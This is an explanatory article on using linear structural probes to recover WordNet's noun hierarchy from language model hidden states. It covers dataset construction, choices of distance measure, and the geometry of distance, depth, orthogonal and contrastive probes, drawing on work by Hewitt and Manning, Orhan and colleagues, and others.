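# Recovering the WordNet noun hierarchy from language model activations with structural probes

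## The WordNet noun hierarchy and the idea of a structural probe

A structural probe tests whether the internal vectors of a neural network contain a known graph. Researchers have tried it on the noun part of WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that sorts English nouns into a hierarchy of kinds, in which a dog is a kind of canine and a canine is a kind of carnivore. Language models learn by predicting text and aren't trained to reproduce this hierarchy. The probe tests whether they nevertheless arrange nouns internally as a tree of kinds.

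### WordNet

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985, according to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993). They wanted a dictionary that people could search by concept and not just by spelling, so WordNet's basic unit is the synset, which consists of one sense and the words that can express it. *Board* belongs to several synsets, including {board, plank} and {board, committee}, and an English speaker can usually tell from the synonyms alone which sense each synset represents.

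WordNet connects noun synsets with "is a kind of" links. If English speakers accept the sentence "a maple is a kind of tree", then tree, the more general concept, is a hypernym of maple, and maple is a hyponym of tree. The relation is transitive, so if a maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, then a maple is a kind of plant. A synset and everything below it form a category. The category *mammal* contains dog and every breed of dog, but not animal, which lies above mammal.

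The documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, prints the full route from dog to the top of the hierarchy:

dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

The chain has 13 links and ends at *entity*, the root, which lies above every other noun synset. Much of it doesn't reflect how people talk about dogs. *Placental* and *chordate* come from zoology, and *whole* and *physical entity* are there mainly to connect branches of the hierarchy. The ordinary text that a language model learns from contains many sentences that treat dogs as animals but very few that treat them as wholes.

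WordNet's designers did intend the hierarchy as a claim about minds, though. It drew on experiments from 1969 in which Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed people's answers to simple statements. People confirmed "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and "a canary has skin" took longer still, as if they had to climb from canary to bird to animal to find the relevant fact. Later results did not fit this account well. For example, people confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is, although both are kinds of bird. Many psychologists concluded that memory for nouns does not work by inheritance down a hierarchy. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and suggested that reaction times may reflect how people use words rather than what the words mean. The same distinction matters for language models because they learn only from how words are used.

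WordNet 3.0 has 82,115 noun synsets and 117,798 distinct noun strings, many of them phrases of several words, according to its statistics page, *wnstats*. Of those strings, 15,935 have more than one sense. This causes problems later because the graph's nodes are senses, while a model's input is words.

The graph is not strictly a tree, in which every node except the root has exactly one parent. WordNet's makers wrote only that a noun "usually" has a single superordinate. *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy* (Koeva and Hristov, 2023) counts 1,421 noun synsets with more than one hypernym, of which 1,387 have two and one has five. For example, a spoon is both cutlery and a container, and a person is both an organism and a causal agent. These synsets are less than 2% of the total, but they affect others too, because everything below *person* inherits both of its routes to the root. *Dog* has a second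 hypernym, *domestic animal*, which sits directly under *animal*, so *dog* is two links from *animal* by that route and seven by the zoological one. The shortest path from *dog* to the root is therefore 8 links rather than 13.

Koeva and Hristov chose the "real" hypernym by hand in each case where WordNet lists more than one. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, then gave the same choices to four fairly small language models, which picked the hand-chosen hypernym 45 to 54% of the time. Guessing would do about as well, since almost every case had two candidates. The models agreed with one another more often than that. Hristov suspects this is because their training data overlaps, and that data almost certainly includes material from WordNet itself. The target graph therefore contains editorial decisions that no amount of reading would settle, and a model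 may have learned some of the hierarchy from descriptions of it rather than from ordinary text about dogs and spoons.

### Hidden states, layers and linear maps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from its previous vector and the vectors of other tokens in the text. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. BERT-large, a 2018 model used in much of the early work, has 24 layers, and each hidden state has 1,024 numbers.

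Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word the same vector in every sentence. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the original probe, contrasts these with contextual models, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it. In such a model, *board* starts from the same vector in a sentence about carpentry as in one about shareholders, but ends up with a different hidden state in each.

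The 1,024 numbers in a hidden state are not labeled, but one can treat hidden states as points in space and measure the distances between them. Raw distances are hard to interpret because a hidden state contains many kinds of information at once, such as the word's meaning, its grammatical role and its place in the sentence. Two nouns may be far apart for reasons unrelated to the kind of thing they name.

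A linear map can set some of that aside. It computes new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones. It can rotate, stretch or flatten the space, but it cannot bend it. In an invented model with three numbers per word, dog is at (1, 0, 5), cat at (1, 1, 0) and river at (6, 0, 5). Dog is slightly closer to river (a distance of 5) than to cat (about 5.1), because dog and cat differ so much in the third coordinate. A linear map that keeps only the first two coordinates puts dog at distance 1 from cat and leaves it at distance 5 from river.

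Structural probes are restricted to linear maps, even though a neural network could extract more, because a powerful enough network can learn to compute the answer from whatever information the vectors hold. Its success would then reveal little about how the vectors are arranged. A linear map has much less capacity to do this, although with enough coordinates it can still memorise a fair amount.

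### From the grammar of sentences to kinds of things

Hewitt and Manning (2019) devised the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to find out whether models trained on plain text represent whole parse trees. A parse tree records the grammatical links between the words in a sentence. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear together, but the chef is the one who is out of food, so the parse tree links *was* to *chef* rather than to *store*.

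Hewitt and Manning represented parse trees as distances. The distance between two words in a parse tree is the number of links on the path between them, and joining every pair of words that are one link apart recovers the tree. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single linear map, the same for every sentence, under which the squared distance between two words' hidden states is close to the number of links between the words. They fitted the map on sentences that linguists had already parsed, then tested it on new ones.

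On BERT-large, the map placed up to 82.5% of the links correctly. Joining each word to the next in a chain got 48.9%. The best baseline, a network with random weights on top of context-free word vectors, reached 59.8%. The argument depends mainly on this last comparison, because the random network had the same capacity to mix information between words as ELMo, a trained model that scored 77%, but had not been trained. The map also needed surprisingly few output coordinates, with no further gain beyond 64 or 128.

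Counting correct links ignores the longer distances, so Hewitt and Manning also reported a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists of numbers. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). If three pairs of words are 2, 4 and 11 links apart and the probe puts them at distances 0.3, 0.5 and 9, the correlation is 1, although none of the numbers match. If the probe puts them at 0.5, 0.3 and 9 instead, the correlation falls to 0.5.

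Hewitt and Manning ended by suggesting that others use the same kind of probe to look for different graphs. WordNet was an obvious candidate because it already has links and path lengths. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) probed for the WordNet hierarchy as well as grammar. They fitted a probe on BERT-large so that distances between hidden states would match distances in WordNet, using pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs that occurred in the same sentence of English web text. To see how much a probe could memorise, they also fitted probes to randomly generated trees. The probes did far better on WordNet than on the random trees.

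Moving from grammar to word meaning changes both how a structural probe must be tested and what its baselines show. Each sentence has its own parse tree, so a probe that works on new sentences has learned something general. WordNet is a single graph that stays the same for every sentence, so a fair test has to hold out some of its nouns. Hewitt and Manning could expect a context-free vector for *chef* to fail because it cannot contain the grammar of a sentence the model has not yet processed. But that vector may very well contain the fact that a chef is a person, so a good score on WordNet does not by itself show that a modern language model captures anything beyond what is in a simple table of word vectors.

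### Orhan and colleagues

The most detailed attempt to recover the noun hierarchy came out of research on how children learn language. Children learn to tell speech sounds apart, then pick out words, then combine them by rules of grammar. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) asked whether neural networks pass through similar stages during training. They used the same kind of probe for speech sounds, noun meanings, and sentence structure. For noun meanings, the target was the WordNet noun graph with *entity* as its root.

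They ran these probes on speech models (versions of Wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recordings) and on two families of text models, Pythia and Llama 2. They also probed copies saved during training, where these existed, to see when each kind of structure appeared. The controls for the speech models were versions trained on music, environmental sounds or French. In the English speech models, structure for speech sounds appeared before structure for words and sentences, roughly as in children, but the networks needed between a hundred and ten thousand times as much language as a child hears. The results did not settle whether word meaning comes before grammar, partly because the speech models developed only a partial version of the noun hierarchy.

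The text models did better. When the probe maps Llama 2's hidden states into two dimensions, it places large categories of nouns sensibly relative to one another but loses many of the exact links between neighbouring synsets. With 200 dimensions, the distances between nouns held out of the fitting correlate with their WordNet distances at about 0.4. The smaller text models score lower. A linear map can therefore recover part of the hierarchy from a model trained on text, but far from all of it.

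The significance of this result depends on whether one is asking if the tree can be read out of the hidden states, how much of it can be read out, or whether the model uses it. A score clearly better than suitable controls is enough to show that the tree can be read out. It does not show how much, because a probe can place animals far from feelings and still place dog closer to horse than to wolf, and a single correlation over all pairs of nouns does not show which distinctions the probe recovered.

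Recovering the hierarchy with a probe does not show that the model uses it. Stanford NLP pointed out that the original probe can show only whether that particular probe can extract a phenomenon, not whether the model has learned it. The hierarchy might sit in the hidden states as a by-product of something else, with no effect on the next word the model produces. Orhan and colleagues accept this limit and write that their conclusions "concern representation rather than inference". Testing whether the model relies on the structure requires changing a hidden state along the directions found by the probe and checking whether the output changes as the hierarchy predicts.

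## Choosing the words, the distances and the test set

Before fitting a probe, Orhan and colleagues had to decide which part of WordNet to use, which word should represent each synset, how far apart two synsets are, and which words to keep for testing. They named the resulting dataset WordNet–Nouns. These decisions set the probe's target and test words, so different ones could have raised or lowered its score without any change in the model.

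### Why only nouns

WordNet also covers verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Orhan and colleagues left them out because a probe can score well on a mixed set just by separating parts of speech. Suppose a test set has 100 nouns and 100 verbs. WordNet has no hypernym links between nouns and verbs, so joining the two hierarchies would require an artificial root above both. In the extreme case, every noun would then be further from every verb than from any other noun, and likewise for verbs. A probe that mapped all the nouns to one point and all the verbs to another would contain no information about kinds of things, but its distances would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.87 with the true ones.

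The problem with adjectives is more basic, because Princeton's WordNet does not arrange them in a hierarchy. *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025) so derived its English adjective pairs, such as *deft* and its hypernym *skillful*, from the Dutch and Polish wordnets. It started with 450 pairs and kept 302 after a manual check, which is far too few for a target like the noun graph.

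Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that using only nouns limits how far their result generalises.

### One word for each synset

Orhan and colleagues illustrate the problem of ambiguous words with *time*, which belongs to 15 synsets. In Open English Wordnet, a successor to the Princeton dictionary, ten of these are nouns and five are verbs. The noun senses are far apart in the hierarchy. A WordNet viewer's page, *Synonyms/Hypernyms (Ordered by Estimated Frequency) of noun time*, gives *attribute* as the hypernym of time in the sense of past, present and future. Time as the fourth coordinate of an event is a kind of *dimension*, time on a clock is a kind of *reading*, and time in jail is a kind of *term*. If the dataset listed the word *time* without specifying a sense, it would have no single correct place in the hierarchy.

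Orhan and colleagues dealt with this in several steps. First, they looked for words that belong to only one synset. *Prison term* belongs only to the jail sense of *time*, so they kept it for that synset and removed the synset's two shared words, *sentence* and *time*. In the same way, they kept *clock time* and *fourth dimension* for two other senses. Removing a shared word from one synset can leave that word in only one other, so they repeated the step.

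This doesn't help with five of the ten noun senses of *time*, such as "a suitable moment" and "a person's experience on a particular occasion", because they have no other word. For ambiguous words like this, Orhan and colleagues removed 9,593 leaf synsets, meaning those with no hyponyms. They reasoned that a word without a sentence around it should count in its general sense rather than a narrow one. They then kept a synset only if at least one of its words belonged to no other remaining synset. At most one of the five senses can therefore keep *time*, and if two or more of them have hyponyms, none can. If a synset still had several words to choose from, they took the most frequent one according to the software package wordfreq.

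The reasoning behind the pruning seems sensible, but having no hyponyms is a rough test of whether a sense is narrow. It depends on how finely WordNet's editors divided a concept, and people may constantly use a sense that has no listed hyponyms. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used frequencies instead. For each word and sense, they divided WordNet's count of the word in that sense by its count in all senses, including verb senses. A word that almost always has one meaning scores close to 1 for that meaning. For each synset they chose the word with the highest score, and they dropped the synset if no word was clearly best. This reduced 17,566 words to 11,735 synset–word pairs. However, many words have no counts, and Nava and Wyart gave them a score of zero, so the method reveals little about rarer words.

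Both methods choose one synset for each word, but neither changes how the model processes the word. When the model receives *time* without context, its hidden state may reflect several senses, even though the researchers assigned the word only one. Some of the probe's errors will come from this mismatch rather than from any lack of hierarchy in the model.

An older approach is to keep every sense and define the distance between two words as the distance between their closest senses. Resnik (1999) reports in *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* that his closest-sense measure rated *tobacco* as more similar to *horse* than to *alcohol*, because *horse* is also slang for heroin and so counts as a narcotic. A structural probe trained on such distances would have to place *horse* near the drugs as well as near the other mammals.

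Orhan and colleagues' last filter kept only synsets whose words all occur in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, so that they could test speech models and text models on the same words. This left 35,352 synset–word pairs, about 43% of the noun synsets in WordNet 3.0. They do not report how many synsets the LibriSpeech filter removed on its own. Researchers who only want to probe text models don't need this filter, and it favours the vocabulary of the older, out-of-copyright books that LibriSpeech's volunteers read aloud. Nava and Wyart needed every noun to be a single token for the language model Gemma 2B. Both filters tend to remove rare words, which models have had the least chance to learn, so scores on these datasets are probably higher than they would be on the whole noun hierarchy.

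WordNet–Nouns includes multi-word names, such as *hunting dog*. These make the task easier in a way that has little to do with the hierarchy, because *hunting dog* and *dog* share a word as well as being close in WordNet.

### What the test words test

Orhan and colleagues put 20% of the synsets in the test set and fitted the probe on the rest. They wanted the same proportion within every category, so that they could measure how well the probe works on each one. Random selection comes close to this for large categories, but a category with five members has about a one in three chance of having none in the test set. Adjusting the split for one category also changes it for others, because a synset belongs to every category above it. Moving *beagle* into the test set, for example, changes the proportions for dogs, carnivores, mammals, animals and so on up to *entity*.

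They solved this by giving every possible split a cost. For each category, the cost is

(number of members in the test set − 0.2 × size of the category)²

and the total is the sum over all categories. (The formula as they print it squares the difference for each member separately. Its minimum would put every synset in the test set, so this is presumably a misprint.) They then searched for a cheap split by simulated annealing. At each step the program moves one randomly chosen synset into or out of the test set. If the cost falls, the move stands. If the cost rises by some amount Δ, the move still stands with probability exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. Accepting some bad moves early on keeps the search from getting stuck with a mediocre split. Orhan and colleagues ran a million steps and multiplied τ by 0.999995 each time, so it ended below 1% of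 its starting value.

They applied the LibriSpeech filter after making this split, so the proportions in the final dataset may differ from 20%, especially in small categories.

This design tests the probe on new words in familiar branches. If *beagle* is in the test set, most other dog breeds are in the training set, and the fitting has already found directions that bring dogs together and keep them away from cats. The probe only has to map *beagle* to roughly the same region as the other dogs. A probe that had only memorised its training words would fail this test, but passing it does not show whether the same linear map would correctly arrange a branch with no words in the training set.

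Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, set a harder test by holding out whole subtrees. They built five separate hierarchies, of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, instead of using WordNet's noun graph as a whole. Every item in these hierarchies has exactly one parent. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Their method learns a map between a child's hidden state and its parent's, so it can work with a parent, such as Japan, that was absent from training. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it has no label for such a parent. To compare the two methods, they had to give the classifier some of the test data.

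They also removed every item whose parent the model could not pick out in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 1,959 of the 4,464 most specific research topics. Their results therefore concern how a model arranges facts it already has. Orhan and colleagues did not check whether their models could identify a noun's parent, so a low score could mean either that the model never learned the fact or that it stores the fact in a form the probe can't find.

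A distance probe doesn't need labels, so it could also be tested on unseen branches of WordNet, for example by removing all the birds from training and then measuring distances among them. A good score would be stronger evidence than any result on the 20% split. A bad score would be harder to interpret, because the directions that separate a finch from a hawk may be unrelated to those that separate a beagle from a poodle, in which case nothing in the training data would have led the probe to them. This is a serious possibility, since Sakata and colleagues found that the relevant directions differ a good deal between their five domains.

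### The original graph or a true tree

Orhan and colleagues define the distance between two synsets as the number of hypernym links on the shortest path between them in WordNet. Some synsets have more than one hypernym, which can create odd shortcuts. For example, *spoon* is a kind of both *cutlery* and *container*, so those two are only two links apart if the path may go down to *spoon* and up again. NLTK's distance function excludes this path because it only uses paths that go up to a shared hypernym and then down. The description Orhan and colleagues give fits either rule.

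Nava and Wyart avoided the problem by turning the graph into a true tree. Where a synset has several hypernyms, they kept the one that puts it deepest below the root, and broke ties alphabetically. *Dog* therefore keeps *canine* and loses *domestic animal*, which puts it seven links below *animal* instead of two and moves every breed of dog down with it. An advantage of the rule is that it is mechanical, unlike Koeva and Hristov's choices by hand. But it systematically favors classifications with more levels. For *dog*, that means the zoological category over the everyday one, though ordinary text might well support the opposite choice.

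They then removed the synsets that had no suitable word and attached each remaining synset to its nearest surviving ancestor. *Living thing* and *physical entity* disappear, since neither has a one-word name. This cuts the path from *dog* to *entity* from 13 links to at most 11, and fewer if Gemma lacks a single token for other synsets on the path. It seems fair not to count steps for which the model has no word, but the distances now depend on one model's vocabulary. Another model could therefore have a different target, and the two scores would not be strictly comparable.

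Nava and Wyart found that words further apart in WordNet occur together less often on average, whether they measured distance on the original graph or on the tree, so the choice made little difference for their purposes. But their result is an average over thousands of pairs, and a probe's score also depends on individual pairs, such as *dog* and *animal*, whose distances on the graph and the tree differ by five links.

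### Is a link a good unit of distance?

In 1989, Roy Rada and colleagues proposed counting links to measure distance in a hierarchy of medical terms, as *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) recounts. They argued that the count behaves as a distance should: nothing is closer to a concept than the concept itself, the distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third concept never makes it shorter. The measure is also simple and has no parameters that a researcher could adjust to improve the score.

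The main objection is that links do not all cover the same distance in meaning. Resnik's example is that *rabbit ears* is one link below *television antenna*, which is a small step, while *phytoplankton* is one link below *living thing*, which is a much larger one. *A Comparison of WordNet and Roget's Taxonomy for Measuring Semantic Similarity* notes that links in such hierarchies tend to get shorter further down. Jiang and Conrath (1997), in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, add that density varies between areas and that WordNet's section on plants is especially dense, so two plants may be many links apart only because botanists have named many levels between them.

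Resnik compared three measures of similarity with students' ratings of 28 pairs of nouns, which they had scored from 0 to 4 for similarity of meaning. The first measure counted links. The second used the information content of the most specific concept that covers both nouns, defined as −log p, where p is the probability that a noun in ordinary text is an instance of that concept. *Nickel* and *dime* are both coins, a concept with quite high information content because few nouns in a text refer to coins. *Nickel* and *credit card* share only *medium of exchange*, which is broader and so has lower information content. The third measure used p without the logarithm. Link counting correlated with the ratings at 0.66, plain probability at 0.67 and information content at 0.79. When Resnik asked ten people to rate the same pairs, their ratings correlated with the students' at 0.90 on average.

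Twenty-eight pairs is a small sample, but some of them are instructive. *Furnace* and *stove* were seven links apart in the version of WordNet he used, and *monk* and *slave* only three. Yet the students rated *furnace* and *stove* 3.11 for similarity, and *monk* and *slave* 0.55. Link counting and information content both ranked the two pairs in the wrong order. Some of the error must therefore come from where WordNet places words, which no distance formula can correct.

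One way to adjust the length of links is to use the logarithm of the path length, as Claudia Leacock and Martin Chodorow did in a measure that *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* also covers. This makes the difference between one link and two matter more than the difference between 11 and 12. The logarithm would not change a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. It would matter only when fitting the probe, where it would give more weight to getting close pairs right.

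Jiang and Conrath gave each link its own length, based on information content. In the simplest version of their measure, a link's length is the logarithm of the ratio of the hypernym's probability to the hyponym's. If text mentioned television antennas of all kinds twice as often as rabbit ears, the link between them would have length 0.7 (using natural logarithms). If it mentioned living things of all kinds 10,000 times as often as phytoplankton, that link would have length 9.2. Budanitsky and Hirst, in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, compared five measures by how well they helped catch misspellings that happen to be real words. Jiang and Conrath's did best, ahead of Resnik's and Leacock and Chodorow's.

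One could fit a structural probe to Jiang and Conrath's distances just as easily, since they still add up along paths. But their link lengths come from word frequencies in text, and language models also learn from text, so a higher score might mean only that the model's hidden states reflect how common words are. Plain link counts come from the editors' decisions alone, so a match with them is harder to attribute to word frequency. They are therefore the better main target for testing whether a model contains WordNet's hierarchy, although a weighted version would be a useful check.

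Orhan and colleagues call their choice of shortest path "questionable". They also concede that a probe need not capture the distance from *dog* to *river* as precisely as the distance from *dog* to *cat*. Their distance probe counts an error of two links equally in both cases, and since most pairs of nouns are far apart, the fit depends mostly on pairs like *dog* and *river*. They therefore also tried a contrastive probe, which only has to put linked synsets closer together than unlinked ones.

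That doesn't help where the links themselves are wrong. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) used GPT-4o to check parts of WordNet against Wikipedia, to get clean hierarchies for testing image recognition. It found the indigo bunting under *finch*, although the bird belongs to the cardinal family. *Tusker* sat directly under *mammal*, so a model that places it right beside *elephant* would lose points. *Instrument* and *musical instrument* appeared as siblings, although one is a kind of the other. *Sweetening WORDNET with DOLCE* (Gangemi, Guarino and colleagues, 2003) found a more general fault in the noun hierarchy, which mixed up concepts with individuals. A physicist is a kind of scientist, whereas Einstein is an individual physicist. Later versions of WordNet mark individuals with a separate type of link, and a researcher has to decide whether to include them.

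### What a replication should report

Two teams could fit the same probe to the same model and get different scores because of these choices. Orhan and colleagues say they will release their code, including the function that matches words to synsets, which would settle many of the details. A careful replication should report at least the following:

- the version of WordNet, and whether links from individuals to kinds count
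- how many synsets each filter removed, along with the final list of synset–word pairs
- the score on words that have only one sense in WordNet, separately from the score on ambiguous words
- whether a path may go down through a shared hyponym, which hypernym survives if the target is a tree, and whether synsets without a word still count as steps
- the share of each category in the test set after all the filters, and how many test names share a word with a training name
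- the score with whole branches held out, and the score on a second target, such as the tree if the main target is the original graph

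## Fitting the probe

### The distance probe

A language model supplies a hidden state h for every noun in the dataset. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. The probe is a matrix B that turns h into a shorter vector, Bh. In the main probe that Orhan and colleagues fitted, Bh has 200 coordinates, so B contains 200 × 5,120 numbers, just over a million. The probe distance between nouns i and j is

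‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

To compute it, one subtracts one hidden state from the other, applies B, squares each coordinate of the result and adds up the squares. Fitting the probe means choosing the entries of B to minimise the total error over pairs of training nouns, where each pair's error is

| path distance between i and j − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

In WordNet, *dog* and *cat* are four links apart (up through *canine* to *carnivore*, then down through *feline*). If the probe distance between them is 5.5, the pair adds an absolute error of 1.5 to the total. Squaring the errors instead would let a few badly placed pairs dominate the fit.

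Hewitt and Manning used the same formula for grammar, except that they divided each sentence's total by the square of its length, so that long sentences would not outweigh short ones. WordNet is one graph, so it needs no such correction. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the formula for grammar, with 64 coordinates.

The probe has a million parameters for about 28,000 training nouns, or roughly 36 per noun. With so many parameters, we can learn little from its error on those nouns.

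### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better than plain distance, but they left the reason an open question. Coenen, Reif and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019).

Take a simplified tree in which dog and cat are kinds of animal and poodle is a kind of dog. Give each link its own axis:

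- animal: (0, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- cat: (0, 1, 0)
- poodle: (1, 0, 1)

Poodle is one step from dog along a new axis. The difference between poodle and cat is (1, −1, 1), and the squares of its entries add up to 3, which is the path distance between them. The squared distance also equals the path distance for the other five pairs. The unsquared distance between poodle and cat is √3, or about 1.7.

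This works because the links are all at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up along a path. Each coordinate can also be read as a category. The first coordinate, for example, is 1 for dog and everything below it, and 0 for everything else. The squared distance then counts the categories that contain one of the two nouns but not the other, and in a tree this count equals the path distance.

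Plain distance fails when three branches meet. These four nouns don't show the problem because they form a chain, poodle–dog–animal–cat, which fits on a straight line. If horse is also directly below animal, then dog, cat and horse are each at distance 1 from animal and at distance 2 from each other. Animal must therefore lie exactly halfway between dog and cat, and also halfway between dog and horse. This puts cat and horse at the same point, although they are two links apart. Squared distance avoids this conflict because the link from animal to horse can have its own axis, the fourth.

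Coenen and colleagues proved that squared distance can represent any tree with n nodes exactly in n − 1 dimensions, while plain distance can represent only chains. For any power of distance below 2, some tree has no exact representation. They also showed that the axes don't have to be chosen in advance. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so placing each child one step in a random direction from its parent gets the distances roughly right. This makes it more plausible that training could produce such an arrangement, though real models only approximate it. In BERT's version of parse trees, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation, when an exact fit would make every link 1.

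With squared distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. This never happens with path distances. As Hewitt and Manning noted, one can take square roots after fitting, which leaves the order of the distances, and therefore the Spearman correlation, unchanged.

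Some researchers still use plain distance. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, asked language models to find paths through small binary trees and probed the hidden states for the trees' distances. They first reduced each hidden state to the 10 directions with the most variation, then fitted plain distances by minimising squared errors. Plain distances cannot exactly fit a tree in which three branches meet at a node, but the probe's distances correlated much better with the true distances than with those of shuffled trees.

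### Which noun is more general

Distances alone do not show which of two linked nouns is the hypernym. Moving every point by the same amount in the same direction changes no distance, so a distance probe does not determine which point is the top of the hierarchy. The scores Orhan and colleagues report therefore concern only the distances between nouns, not which noun is more general.

Hewitt and Manning added a depth probe for this purpose. It fits a matrix B so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² matches the number of links between a word and the root. In the example tree, with *animal* as the root, the squared lengths are 0 for *animal*, 1 for *dog* and *cat*, and 2 for *poodle*. The hyponym in a linked pair is the noun with the greater length. Limisiewicz and Mareček fitted depth probes to WordNet as well as to grammar. Fitting one to WordNet requires choosing how to define a noun's depth, since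 *dog* is 8 or 13 links from *entity* depending on the route.

Dawes and colleagues read depth from a single weighted sum of coordinates instead. This is just as exact in the example tree, where every coordinate is 0 or 1 and so equals its square. When they trained on trees with one or two levels below the root and tested on trees with three or four, the distance probe transferred well, but the correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They suggest that depth depends on a stable reference point at the root, while distance depends only on the relative positions of two nodes.

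The loss can also encode the direction of each link. Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, fitted a map under which each of a parent's coordinates should be no greater than the same coordinate of its child. The example tree meets this condition. Dog (1, 0, 0) does not exceed poodle (1, 0, 1) in any coordinate, but cat (0, 1, 0) exceeds it in the second, so cat is not a hypernym of poodle. Kim and Joe applied the method to Wikipedia categories, using vectors from models built for document search. Their map sets negative outputs to zero, so it is not strictly linear, and they present it as a tool for building hierarchies rather than a test of what the vectors contain.

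### The orthogonal probe

The individual entries of B are hard to interpret because many different matrices give exactly the same distances. If one rotates all the mapped points together, B changes but no distance does. Limisiewicz and Mareček removed this ambiguity with a standard result of linear algebra. Any square matrix B equals UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal (they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths) and D only multiplies each coordinate by a number. Writing x for h_i − h_j,

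‖Bx‖² = (UDVᵀx)ᵀ(UDVᵀx) = xᵀVD(UᵀU)DVᵀx = xᵀVD²Vᵀx = ‖DVᵀx‖²

Because U preserves lengths, UᵀU is the identity matrix, and U cancels out of the distance. This leaves a rotation, Vᵀ, followed by a list of multipliers called the scaling vector. A coordinate with a multiplier of zero does not affect the distance, so the scaling vector shows which rotated coordinates the probe uses.

They fitted the rotation V and the scaling vector directly, with a penalty that keeps V close to orthogonal. This let them fit several structures at once, with one shared rotation and a separate scaling vector for each structure. If they had fitted a separate matrix for each structure and then decomposed it, each would have had its own rotation, and the coordinates would not have corresponded across structures.

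At layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe for WordNet distances used 131 of the 1,024 rotated coordinates and the probe for grammatical distances used 126, with none in common. The probe for WordNet depth used 20, including 18 that the WordNet distance probe also used. Rescaling the original coordinates without rotating them lowered the best correlation with WordNet distances from 0.80 to 0.56, so the hierarchy does not line up well with the individual numbers in a hidden state.

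Limisiewicz and Mareček acknowledge that their loss is not convex, so the fitting can settle on a solution that isn't the best one. The ordinary probe's loss is convex in the entries of BᵀB, but limiting B to 200 output coordinates removes the guarantee of finding the best solution.

Orhan and colleagues fitted separate 200-dimensional probes for noun meaning and grammar in Llama 2. They used the angles between the two subspaces to score their alignment from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The scores ranged from 0.038 to 0.042 across layers, so they concluded that the subspaces are mostly unaligned. But two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would score 200/5,120, or 0.039, on average, so the result gives no reason to think that training made the two structures less aligned.

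### The contrastive probe

Fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of training nouns are directly linked in WordNet, so the links themselves hardly affect the distance probe's fit. The contrastive probe that Orhan and colleagues also fitted uses the same squared distance but a different loss. For a noun i, a linked noun j and a set N of unlinked nouns, the loss is

−log [ exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²) / Σ exp(−‖B(h_i − h_k)‖²) ], with the sum over all k in N

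Suppose that i is *dog*, the linked noun is *canine* at probe distance 1, and the unlinked nouns are *wolf* at 2 and *river* at 9. Moving *wolf* from 2 to 3 lowers the loss by about 1, while moving *river* from 9 to 20 lowers it by less than 0.001. The exponential gives distant nouns almost no weight, so the fit mainly separates a noun's linked nouns from unlinked nouns close to it. The drawback is that a probe distance can no longer be read as a number of links.

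The loss comes from *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017), which used no language model and instead learned a separate position in hyperbolic space for each WordNet noun synset. Hyperbolic space is curved so that its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. Nickel and Kiela chose this loss to avoid pushing nouns from separate subtrees arbitrarily far apart, since the subtrees themselves might be close.

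Orhan and colleagues replaced the free positions with a linear map of hidden states and changed which pairs count as linked. Nickel and Kiela had linked each noun to all its ancestors, so *dog* was linked to both *animal* and *entity*, which gave 743,241 related pairs. Orhan and colleagues included only direct links, so their loss treats *dog* and *animal* as unlinked, just like *dog* and *river*, and can penalize a probe for keeping *dog* close to *animal*.

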